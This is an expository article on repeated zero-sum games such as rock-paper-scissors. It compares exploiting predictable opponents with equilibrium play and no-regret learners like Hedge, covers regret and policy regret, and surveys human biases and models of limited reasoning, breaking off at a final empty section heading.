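# When to exploit a predictable opponent and when to rely on no-regret learning

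## Repeated games, equilibrium play and the cost of caution

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. One of its oldest subjects is the two-player contest in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single round offers little to analyse, but over a thousand rounds each player builds up a record of the other's moves. Each can then look for habits in that record and bet on them, or play in a way that works equally well against anybody.

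A player can follow a rule that assumes nothing about the opponent, or build an opponent model, an estimate of how the opponent chooses its moves, and play to profit from it. The rule may be a fixed random mixture of moves or a no-regret learner, which adapts to results and in the long run does about as well per round as the best single move in hindsight. Such rules win less than they could against a biased opponent, but using a model can lead to heavy losses if the model is wrong or if the opponent has been faking a habit to exploit the player's response.

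### The game and its value

In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie gives both players 0. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
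| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent receives the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the two payoffs always add up to zero, which is what "zero-sum" means. In a repeated zero-sum game, as *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) describes it, the actions and payoffs stay the same every round, but the players remember past rounds and may change their strategies. A player's total payoff is the sum over all rounds.

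*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a mixed strategy as a set of non-negative numbers, one for each action, that add up to one. The player draws an action at random with those probabilities. A player who uses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s earns on average p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These three figures always sum to zero, so either all of them are zero or at least one is negative. If one is negative, an opponent who knows the mixture can keep playing that action and win on average. All three are zero only when r, p and s are each one third. Uniform random play is therefore the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average. It is also the game's only equilibrium, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes.

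The value of this game is zero. A glossary in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the value of a zero-sum game as a number v such that one player can guarantee to receive at least v and the other can guarantee to pay at most v. In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, John von Neumann (1928) proved that finite zero-sum games have such a value when both players may use mixed strategies. This result, the minimax theorem, is not obvious, because a player who has to reveal a mixture first seems to be at a disadvantage and might be able to guarantee less than the amount the opponent can hold that player to. A strategy that secures the value whatever the opponent does is called an equilibrium strategy, or minimax play.

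The word "equilibrium" comes from Nash's more general theory. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opposing strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Nash observed that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of "good strategies" in von Neumann's older theory.

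### An opponent who favours rock

Suppose now that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, choosing independently each round. Rock ties half the time, wins a quarter and loses a quarter, so it earns 0 on average. Paper wins half the time and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Scissors wins a quarter of the time and loses half, for an average of −0.25. The best response is therefore to play paper every time, which earns 250 on average over a thousand rounds, while uniform random play earns an average of 0.

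The uniform player earns that zero even though the opponent is making a real mistake. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that the same happens in any symmetric zero-sum game (one in which the players could swap seats without changing anything) whose equilibrium strategy uses every action. Nash showed that an equilibrium strategy gives weight only to actions that are optimal against the other side's equilibrium strategy. If it gives weight to every action, then all of the opponent's actions do equally well against it, and the opponent loses nothing by choosing badly. Equilibrium play therefore can't exploit a lopsided mixture of sound moves, but it can profit from other mistakes. If the rules allowed a fourth move that lost to the other three, the equilibrium strategy would never use it and would win 1 whenever the opponent did.

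*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) defines the forfeited amount as the payoff of the best response to the opponent's actual strategy minus the value of the game. Against the half-rock opponent, this amount is 0.25 per round. Exploiting the opponent means collecting some of it, that is, earning more than the value of the game by taking advantage of the opponent's departures from equilibrium.

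The trouble with playing paper every time is that an opponent who notices will switch to scissors and win 1 per round. Exploitability measures this exposure. In the definition used by *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), it is the value of the game minus the worst payoff that the strategy can meet with:

exploitability of a strategy = value of the game − its average payoff against the most damaging reply

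Uniform play has exploitability 0. The half-rock opponent has exploitability 0.25, since paper is the most damaging reply to it. Playing paper every time has exploitability 1, the highest possible in this game, so a player who does this to exploit the half-rock opponent becomes four times as exploitable as that opponent. The ratio is larger for smaller biases. If an opponent plays rock 34% of the time and the other two 33% each, the best response is still to play paper every time, which earns 0.01 per round and has exploitability 1.

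One round against scissors cancels the average gain from four rounds against the half-rock mixture. In a thousand-round match, a player who always plays paper comes out ahead of uniform play only if the opponent favours rock for more than 800 rounds before switching to scissors. A sensible player would retreat after a run of losses, so the result depends heavily on how quickly it can detect the change. The opponent may also have shown the bias deliberately. It loses nothing on average by favouring rock against uniform play, so it can keep doing so for as long as it likes, lose 0.25 per round once the other player switches to paper, and then turn to scissors.

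The player also sees only the opponent's moves, not the probabilities behind them, and has to infer a strategy, usually by counting. In an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), an opponent plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in a hundred rounds, and the natural model is a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%. Scissors is the best response and would earn 0.35 per round if the model were exact. Models based on small samples are often poor. An opponent who plays uniformly will show rock ten times or more in about 9% of twenty-round stretches. Counting can also fail to reveal a pattern. In another example from the paper, an opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. The counts come out equal, as they would for a uniform player, but someone who noticed the rotation could win every round.

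Equilibrium strategies tend to be "overly conservative" against opponents of limited rationality, as Liu, Wu and colleagues write in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022), but a best response to an estimated model isn't guaranteed to be safe if the estimate is off. *StratFormer* (2026) starts from the same tension in games with hidden information, such as poker. A player can compromise by leaning only part of the way towards paper, and can fix in advance how much it is willing to risk.

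### Why opponents have habits at all

None of this would matter if opponents played the equilibrium strategy, or if their departures from it were random noise that averaged out. Bounded rationality is the reason to expect more regular departures. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that people's limited ability to compute and predict makes their choices at best a crude approximation to the rationality of game-theoretic models. Because their attention, memory and foresight are limited, players fall back on shortcuts, and someone who keeps using the same shortcut keeps making the same kind of error.

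In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time, but a person may know this and still fail to do it. People cannot play completely at random, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, and they have beliefs and preferences that a rival can study from past matches. A human rival has the same kind of limits when trying to find the pattern.

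### Where caution is a good default

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium play is a strong default when a player has no better information. It secures at least the value of the game against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy in advance. Preparing for the worst reply is reasonable in these games because the opponent gains exactly what the player loses and so has every reason to look for that reply. McCracken and Bowling add that a player can compute the strategy before the match, which avoids a weak opening period while a model of the opponent takes shape. Poker provides the best-known evidence that the approach works at scale, and Li and Huang note that the guarantee underlies the superhuman poker programs of the past decade.

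The default also rests on a property of two-player zero-sum games. Even when such a game has many equilibria, a player can choose an equilibrium strategy without guessing which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. All the equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, as Nash (1950) remarked in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, and a player's strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from any other.

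Outside zero-sum games, there may be no single equilibrium value for a player to secure, and strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. In a small example from Nash's 1951 paper, two players each choose between two options. Each receives 1 if their choices match and loses 10 if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, and so is both players tossing a fair coin. Each player receives 1 in the matching equilibria but averages −4.5 in the coin-toss equilibrium. If the players follow different matching equilibria, each loses 10.

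The coin toss is the cautious strategy in this game, because it guarantees −4.5 whatever the partner does and no other strategy guarantees more. But that is far below the 1 available from a match, and the partner has no wish to inflict the worst case. If the partner leans even slightly towards one option, choosing that option earns more than tossing the coin. Being predictable, which is dangerous in rock-paper-scissors, helps here, because both players gain from a match and a partner who notices the player's habit will go along with it. Minimax play assumes that the opponent's goals are the reverse of one's own. McCracken and Bowling warn that when they are not, it can earn much less than the game and the opponent allow. Observing what people actually do then becomes more important. Nash relied on such observation for another of his examples with several equilibria, reporting that empirical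 tests showed a tendency towards one of them.

### What "should" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes descriptive theories of how people decide from prescriptive theories, which recommend decisions to an agent with particular abilities, and from the normative standards used to judge the results. "Should" is used here in the prescriptive sense, not a moral one, and means that a player should do what earns more, given what it knows and how much loss it can bear. If a player believes there is a one in ten chance that the opponent has already switched to scissors, and otherwise expects the half-rock mixture, playing paper earns an expected 0.125 per round, compared with zero for uniform play. If the chance is one in five, paper has no advantage. Two players with identical beliefs may still choose differently, because a run of fifty lost rounds would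 ruin one but not the other. Müller and colleagues also make the choice between equilibrium play and a no-regret learner depend on the player's risk aversion.

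## What a no-regret guarantee promises and what it misses

A player facing the half-rock opponent need not choose between uniform play and paper every time. It can start from the uniform mixture and shift it gradually towards whatever has been paying off. No-regret learners work this way, and regret measures how well they do it:

regret after T rounds = total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight − total payoff actually earned

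Write a_t for the player's action in round t, b_t for the opponent's, and u(a, b) for the payoff from playing a against b. Then

R(T) = max over a of [u(a, b_1) + … + u(a, b_T)] − [u(a_1, b_1) + … + u(a_T, b_T)]

Regret is the total payoff the best comparator strategy would have earned minus the total the player earned. The comparators here are the fixed actions, which in rock-paper-scissors means always playing rock, always playing paper or always playing scissors. If the opponent plays rock 50 times, paper 25 times and scissors 25 times while the player breaks even, the regret is 25, because always playing paper would have won 50 rounds and lost 25.

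A no-regret learner is a rule whose regret per round tends to zero against every opponent, including one who knows the rule. It has to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who could predict every action would win every round. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against any move sum to zero, so at least one fixed action would have broken even or better against the same moves.

James Hannan and David Blackwell devised the first no-regret rules in the 1950s. Freund and Schapire (1997) credit them in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* and present Hedge, which has a stronger guarantee and is now the standard rule. They built Hedge from an earlier prediction method by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Freund and Schapire (1996) point out in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that Hannan's rule required the whole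 payoff table in advance. Hedge requires only what each action would have earned in the rounds already played.

### Hedge step by step

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Draw an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what each action would have earned against the opponent's move.
4. Multiply each action's weight by e raised to the power η × that payoff, and go back to step 2.

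The learning rate η sets how strongly each result changes the mixture. After any number of rounds, an action's weight equals exp(η × its total past payoff), the form used in *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026).

In a match of 1,000 rounds with η = 0.047, if the half-rock opponent shows exactly its expected proportions, the totals after 20 rounds are 0 for rock, 5 for paper and −5 for scissors. Hedge then plays paper 41% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 26%. After 200 rounds, the totals for paper and scissors are 50 and −50, and Hedge plays paper 90% of the time.

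The proof of the guarantee follows the sum of the weights, W, which starts at n for a game with n actions. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and Hedge's expected payoff in a round is x, W grows in that round by a factor of at most exp(ηx + η²/2). After T rounds, W is therefore at most n × exp(ηX + η²T/2), where X is Hedge's total expected payoff. But W is also at least as large as the weight of the best action alone, exp(ηB), where B is that action's total payoff. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

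B − X ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to leave bad actions. A large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to chance. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) minimises the same expression and finds the best compromise at η = √(2 ln n / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(2T ln n)

In *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*, Guo, Mu and Yang (2024) state the bound as √((T/2) ln n) for losses between 0 and 1. Rock-paper-scissors payoffs run from −1 to 1, which is twice that range, so the bound doubles. It is 47 over 1,000 rounds, or less than 0.05 per round, and falls to less than 0.005 per round over 100,000 rounds. The bound applies to the average over the player's own random draws, and luck can move the actual score by an amount that also grows like √T. Freund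 and Schapire note that, in general, no rule can improve on the square-root growth by more than a constant factor.

### Profiting from a lopsided opponent without a model

If the best fixed action earns g per round, Hedge's expected total is at least gT − √(2T ln n). This is positive once

T > 2 ln n / g²

Against the half-rock opponent, g is 0.25 and the break-even horizon is about 35 rounds. When g is 0.02, the horizon is about 5,500 rounds. Against the opponent who plays rock 34% of the time, g is 0.01 and the horizon is about 22,000 rounds. Halving g makes the horizon four times as long. Hedge will usually be ahead sooner, because the formula allows for the worst possible order of the opponent's moves. The formula also assumes a learning rate chosen for that horizon. A learner tuned for 1,000 rounds adapts more slowly, and the same inequality guarantees that it is ahead of the half-rock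 opponent only after about 104 rounds.

Over 1,000 rounds, Hedge earns at least 203 on average against this opponent without estimating anyone's strategy, compared with 250 for always playing paper and 0 for uniform play. If the opponent is an expert, Hedge loses at most 47 on average, while always playing paper could lose 1,000. Freund and Schapire gave the possibility of gaining from a weak opponent as one reason to learn during play instead of computing an equilibrium strategy beforehand, since the opponent "may not be truly adversarial". Over T rounds, Müller and colleagues describe this as risking a loss of order √T for a possible gain of order T, and their own algorithm limits that loss to a constant.

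Hedge is not quite as free of assumptions as it sounds. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey of the rule and its relatives, describes it as a soft version of fictitious play, in which a player counts the opponent's past moves and best-responds as if they came from a fixed mixture. Hedge's weights likewise depend only on how often the opponent has made each move, not on the order of the moves. Its guarantee holds against every opponent, but it can mostly exploit only those whose predictability shows up in a simple count of their moves.

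Against the player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order, every fixed action earns zero over each three-round cycle, so the bound guarantees no profit. Hedge loses a little because, after the opponent's rock, it puts more weight on paper, which ties with the opponent's next move, paper, and loses to the one after, scissors. With the learning rate set for 1,000 rounds, Hedge ends the match about 15 points down on average.

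### A pattern that no fixed action can use

The rotating player ignores what the other side does. Researchers call such an opponent oblivious. An adaptive opponent is one whose moves depend on the other player's moves. A very simple example is the myopic best responder, who plays the best response to the other player's last move. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) describes it as an opponent "who just assumes that tomorrow will be exactly like today" and shows how to beat it even without knowing the payoffs.

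In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the payoffs can beat it by playing scissors, paper and rock in a cycle:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Scissors | Paper | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Rock | Scissors |
| Myopic best responder | Any | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| Player's payoff | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent always plays the move that beats the player's previous one. After the player plays scissors, for example, the opponent plays rock, so the player switches to paper. By continuing this cycle, the player wins every round after the first and scores about 1,000 over a thousand rounds.

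The opponent in that match repeats rock, scissors, paper. Each fixed action wins one round in three, loses one and ties one, so the best fixed action in hindsight earns about zero. A learner that earned nothing against this sequence would have almost no regret, although it could have won about 1,000 points.

A better mixture doesn't help either. Suppose a player draws each move independently, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. It loses when it repeats its last move, which has probability r² + p² + s². It wins when it plays the move that its last move beats, which has probability rp + ps + sr. The probability of winning never exceeds the probability of losing, and the two are equal only under uniform play, so a fixed mixture can at best break even. Hedge does no better because its mixture changes so little from one round to the next. Swap regret, a stricter measure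 that considers replacing each action separately, doesn't reveal the missed opportunity either, because a uniform player's current move carries no information about the opponent's current move.

Guo and colleagues study a stronger opponent with a similar name, which knows Hedge's current mixture and best-responds to it. Hedge's expected payoff therefore never exceeds the value of the game in any round. Guo and colleagues prove that play eventually repeats in a cycle if the payoffs are rational numbers, the game has a single equilibrium that uses every action, and a further technical condition holds. Over this cycle, the opponent's average play is exactly an equilibrium strategy, so every fixed action averages the value of the game. Comparing Hedge with fixed actions again fails to reveal the pattern, even though it is perfectly regular.

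### Counting the opponent's reaction

Regret compares the learner's score with what the best fixed action would have scored against the same opponent moves. This comparison is odd when the opponent is adaptive because, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, it supposes that the learner plays different moves while the opponent still reacts to the original ones. They add that a learner can get low regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, if one action always provokes a response against which every action scores equally badly, a learner who repeats that action has little regret but a very low score.

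Their alternative is policy regret, which compares the player's payoff with what a comparator would have earned if the player had really used it from the start and the opponent had reacted accordingly:

policy regret = payoff of the best comparator, with the opponent reacting to it − payoff actually earned

Ordinary regret and policy regret agree against an oblivious opponent but can differ greatly against an adaptive one. Policy regret is generally harder to keep low, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no rule can keep it low against every opponent with unlimited memory. In their example, the opponent reacts only to the player's first move. One particular first move leads to the maximum loss in every later round, and any other leads to no losses at all. A player who chooses the bad move cannot recover, yet has zero ordinary regret because all actions do equally badly from then on.

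If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, low policy regret becomes possible. The player holds each action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and gives an ordinary no-regret learner only the average result of each batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent is responding to the action that the player is now holding, so the learner sees what a lasting commitment would bring. The policy regret is then at most

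τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

for losses between 0 and 1, where R(T/τ) is the learner's ordinary regret bound over T/τ rounds. The middle term pays for the rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch. With a learner whose regret grows like √T, the best batch length gives a policy regret that grows like T to the power 2/3, which is slower than T but faster than √T.

This is still not enough for a player facing the myopic best responder, because the comparators are constant actions, and each of them loses to this opponent in every round after the first. If the player always chooses rock, for example, the opponent plays paper from the second round on. The table shows approximate results for three ways of playing 1,000 rounds, leaving out the first round.

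| Player's strategy | Average payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock every time | −1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Uniform random play | 0 | 27 | −1,000 |
| Scissors, paper, rock in a cycle | 1,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 |

Under policy regret, a player who loses every round has done as well as its comparators, and one who breaks even has beaten them by 1,000 points. The batching method hurts the player here. With batches of ten, the player repeats each action ten times and loses at least nine rounds out of ten, while still meeting its policy-regret guarantee.

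Ordinary regret would at least have shown that performance to be poor. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that ordinary regret and policy regret can conflict. In their example, a player whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the last two actions differed, the player earns 0 whatever it does. Constant play is best and earns 1/2 per round, but its ordinary regret grows by 1/2 per round because switching in any given round would have earned 1. Any sequence with low ordinary regret must earn very little.

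They also show that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret rules, meaning that the last few moves have little effect on the current mixture. Hedge is stable. The myopic best responder is at the opposite extreme because its next move depends entirely on the last one, which is why neither measure reveals the winning cycle when the comparators are constant.

### Comparators that look at the history

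The gap closes once the comparators can react too. Freund and Schapire set up Hedge so that it can weigh "experts" instead of single actions. An expert is a rule that recommends a move or a mixture of moves every round. Hedge keeps a weight for each expert, follows one at random in proportion to the weights, and scores all of them against the opponent's actual move. The bound stays the same, except that n is now the number of experts.

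One useful expert for rock-paper-scissors recommends paper after the player plays scissors, rock after paper, and scissors after rock. Against the myopic best responder, this advice wins every round from the second on, whether or not the player followed it in the previous round. The expert's score therefore rises by 1 per round, and Hedge soon follows this expert almost exclusively.

Hedge can find this expert even if nobody identifies it in advance. There are 27 rules that choose a move from the player's own last move, because each of the three possible last moves can lead to any of three next moves. Running Hedge on all 27 limits regret to about 81 over 1,000 rounds, which guarantees the player an expected score of more than 900 points against the myopic best responder. Because the 27 rules include the three constant actions, the worst expected loss against an expert opponent rises only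 from 47 to 81.

Looking one round back is enough here. A player facing an opponent who remembers k rounds has a best response that uses only those k rounds, according to a result in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). But a player who doesn't know k must allow for longer memories, and then the number of rules grows very quickly:

| What the rules can use | Number of rules | Regret bound over 1,000 rounds | Break-even horizon if the best rule earns 0.25 per round |
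|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 47 | 35 |
| Player's own last move | 27 | 81 | 105 |
| Both players' last moves | 19,683 | 141 | 316 |
| Both players' last two moves | about 4 × 10³⁸ | 422 | 2,850 |
| Both players' last three moves | about 7 × 10³⁴⁷ | 1,266 | 25,600 |

The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, so with 19,683 rules as experts it is only three times as large as with three. But each extra round of memory multiplies both that logarithm and the break-even horizon by nine. With three rounds of memory, the bound no longer guarantees a profit in a thousand-round match, even if one of the rules wins every time.

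Running Hedge on all 19,683 rules takes much less computation than their number suggests, because it is mathematically the same as running nine separate copies of ordinary Hedge with the same learning rate, one for each combination of last moves. Each copy runs only when its combination has just occurred. In *Conditional universal consistency*, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) studied procedures of this kind, which sort past rounds into categories and learn within each one. They proved that a player can earn nearly as much per round as if it had known the opponent's average behaviour in every category. With too many categories, however, each contains too few rounds to learn from. In their extreme case, every round is its own category, so matching the comparators would mean predicting each move perfectly. Even two rounds of memory require 81 categories, which leaves an average of about twelve rounds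 per category in a thousand-round match.

A player may also be unsure which features of the history matter. In *Adaptive Bandits*, Maillard and Munos (2011) let the learner consider many ways of sorting histories into classes and measure its regret against the best mapping from classes to actions. The learner sees only the payoff of the action it takes. Their tractable algorithms have regret of order T^(2/3) C^(1/3) √(ln M), where T is the length of the match, C is the number of classes and M is the number of candidate ways of sorting. Regret therefore depends mostly on the length of the match and the number of classes, and uncertainty about the type of pattern adds fairly little.

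All of these methods still score an expert on the history that actually occurred. That is harmless against the myopic best responder, because the right expert wins from any starting point. It fails when a rule helps only by changing what the opponent does later. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. Each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but mutual cooperation earns each player 0.6 per round and mutual defection only 0.2. Two ordinary no-regret learners end up defecting. Sorting rounds by history changes nothing, because defection looks better in every category. If both players use tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, each earns 0.6 per round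 but has ordinary regret that grows in proportion to T.

The remedy is to combine the two ideas, letting comparators react to history and the opponent react to the comparators. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret this way, with a fixed set of history-dependent policies as comparators. When the comparators are rules that use the last move, the three players in the earlier table have policy regrets of about 2,000, 1,000 and 0, which finally ranks them correctly.

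Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues also let the comparator change its rule during the match. They show that no learner can then keep regret growing more slowly than T unless the comparator changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to the last m rounds isn't always enough, because a player can encode older events in its own recent moves. They assume instead that the influence of the past fades exponentially. Even then, the bound for one of their practical algorithms contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds the algorithm tracks. In rock-paper-scissors, each extra round multiplies that factor by nine, because each round has nine possible pairs of moves.

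### Whether no-regret learning and exploitation are opposed

The argument for treating exploitation and no-regret learning as opposites is that a no-regret guarantee compares the learner only with fixed actions. Against some predictable opponents, such as the myopic best responder, no fixed action earns more than the value of the game, so matching the best one isn't exploitation. On this argument, a player who wants to exploit such an opponent must give up no-regret learning and model the opponent instead.

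The no-regret guarantee sets a minimum, and a no-regret learner can earn more. The cycling player has a regret of −1,000 against the myopic best responder, but it has no protection against other opponents, because anyone who notices the cycle can win every round. A player who uses the cycle while it works and switches permanently to Hedge after a few losses keeps the winnings and is still a no-regret learner.

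Using fixed actions as the comparators is only a convention, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. If the comparators are instead the 27 one-move rules, a no-regret learner must beat the myopic best responder in nearly every round of a long match. An opponent model can also serve as an expert that recommends the best response to its prediction, and Hedge will follow it as long as it performs well.

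Fixed actions earn nothing against the rotating player or the myopic best responder. They do earn something against an opponent who favours one move, and ordinary Hedge already exploits that bias.

Two real conflicts remain. The first arises with opponents whose later behaviour depends on how the player treats them now. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, observe that a comparison with one action on a fixed sequence of payoffs gives little guidance on how to steer that sequence, and adding experts that are scored on the actual history doesn't change this. The second is that a player can't include every possible pattern among its experts and still learn within a match of reasonable length, so it has to decide in advance which habits are plausible. That is a judgement about the opponent, much like the one behind an explicit model.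 But if it is wrong, the player with 27 experts loses at most 81 points on average in 1,000 rounds, while a player who trusts a wrong model to the end can lose every round.

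## The biases people show in repeated games

A player who can't test every possible pattern needs a short list of likely ones. Experiments on people provide one and show how strong the habits are. Most are weaker than the half-rock opponent's. Some appear only in group averages, and at least one well-known bias often runs in the opposite direction.

### The main habits

People who try to produce a random sequence usually switch too often. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a run of four or more equal results about 77% of the time. Research reviewed in *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) shows that people who imitate a coin leave out such runs and keep heads and tails too evenly balanced. A player switches too often if the chance of repeating the last move is below one half in a game with two moves, or one third in a game with three.

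The gambler's fallacy is the corresponding error in prediction, the belief that a result is "due" because it has been rare. Blum and Dutz turn it into an exact rule, which is to play the best response to the move the other player has used least often so far. People who set exams show a similar instinct. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, recount a field study of tests such as the American SAT, whose makers balanced the positions of the correct answers instead of randomising them, which candidates could exploit when they guessed.

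Win-stay lose-shift means repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. An exact rule also needs to specify what to do after a tie and which move to switch to. Blum and Dutz analyse versions that treat a tie as a win or as a loss. People show only a tendency towards win-stay lose-shift, in that they are more likely to repeat a move after a win than after a loss.

The myopic best responder's habit of playing to beat the other player's last move is easy to confuse with win-stay lose-shift:

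| Last round | Win-stay lose-shift plays | Myopic best responder plays |
|---|---|---|
| Rock beat scissors | Rock | Rock |
| Rock lost to paper | Paper or scissors | Scissors |
| Rock tied with rock | Depends on the version | Paper |

Brockbank and Vul warn that researchers can mistake a simple reaction to the opponent's last move for a more complex habit based on wins and losses. The two rules lead to the same move after every win and may do so after every loss, so ties are the most useful rounds for telling them apart.

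The last habit is shallow reasoning about the other player. In the Edgar Allan Poe story that Eliaz and Rubinstein's title refers to, a schoolboy wins all the marbles in his school by guessing whether another boy is holding an odd or even number. A simple opponent who won with "even" will switch to "odd". A slightly cleverer opponent considers switching, decides it is too obvious, and stays with "even". The boy wins by judging where each opponent's reasoning stops and going one step further.

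### Models of limited reasoning

Level-k models make a ladder out of this story. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other player, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one assumption. Their k-step player expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in the right proportions, but overlooks anyone who thinks equally far or further. The share of players who take k steps is

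f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Values of τ between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default. At that value, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more.

They illustrate the model with a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who take no steps average 50, so a one-step player picks 33. With τ at 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. That gives an average of 40, so the two-step player picks 27. The equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero. Real groups usually average between 20 and 35 and move towards zero only when they play repeatedly, so someone who picks zero at the start will probably lose.

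In rock-paper-scissors, the usual version of the model predicts no bias at any level. It assumes that level-0 players, who take no steps of reasoning, choose uniformly. Every reply to uniform play earns zero on average, so level-1 players are indifferent and also choose uniformly, as do players at every higher level. The model becomes useful only with a different starting habit, and most of its prediction then comes from the habit assumed. If level 0 repeats its last move, level 1 is the myopic best responder, and level 2 beats level 1 by cycling through scissors, paper and rock.

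*ElementaryNet* (2025) gives some evidence that both level-0 behavior and further steps of reasoning matter for predicting people's choices. It describes a neural network designed to be unable to represent strategic reasoning. On data from 12 experimental studies, the network predicted choices poorly by itself. When it was used as the level-0 part of a model with further steps of reasoning, the combined model did about as well as GameNet, an earlier network without that restriction.

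Quantal response models drop a different assumption, that players always carry out their best response. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(λ × EU(a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(λ × EU(b))]

where EU(a) is the payoff the player expects from a, and λ measures how sharply the player responds to differences in payoff. A λ of zero gives uniform play, and a very large λ gives a best response. Against the half-rock opponent, a player with correct beliefs and a λ of 4 would choose paper 67% of the time, rock 24% and scissors 9%. Cheap mistakes are therefore more common than expensive ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players err in this way and correctly anticipate one another's errors. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play satisfies that condition too, so the model can't explain a habit such as repeating a winning move without some form of memory.

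Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of these ideas in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with two actions each. They took the gap between random guessing and a neural network trained on the same data, and scored each model by how much of it the model closed. Nash equilibrium closed 22% of the gap. A model with one step of reasoning, quantal response and risk aversion closed 82%, and a version whose reasoning depth and noise varied from game to game closed 97%. Zhu and colleagues also estimated that people respond to payoffs far more sharply than they expect others to, which fits Camerer and colleagues' assumption that players underrate their opponents.

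These results describe how people play before they can learn from experience, since participants received no feedback and met a new partner in every game. Every game also had an equilibrium in which neither player randomised, which excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, where the main question is how players use the history of the match.

### A learning model that contains several habits

Experience-weighted attraction, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in 1999, does use the history. Each action has a score called its attraction. In a simplified form, every round updates it as follows:

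new attraction = φ × old attraction + w × what the action earned or would have earned

The weight w is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for the others. The number φ sets how much of the past the player retains, and δ sets how much weight it gives to payoffs it would have received from other actions. The player then chooses with the quantal response formula, using attractions in place of expected payoffs. The full model has another parameter that controls whether attractions behave like totals or averages.

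Particular settings produce rules that are already familiar:

| φ | δ | λ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Moderate | Hedge, with learning rate λ |
| 1 | 1 | Very large | Fictitious play |
| 0 | 1 | Very large | Myopic best responder |
| 0 | 0 | Very large | Win-stay lose-shift, random after a tie |

In this model, Hedge and the myopic best responder differ only in how much they remember and how sharply they respond. Fitting the model to someone's moves can place that person between these two extremes. The model can't represent the gambler's fallacy, because a player with this bias expects a move less the more often it has appeared.

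### Putting a price on a bias

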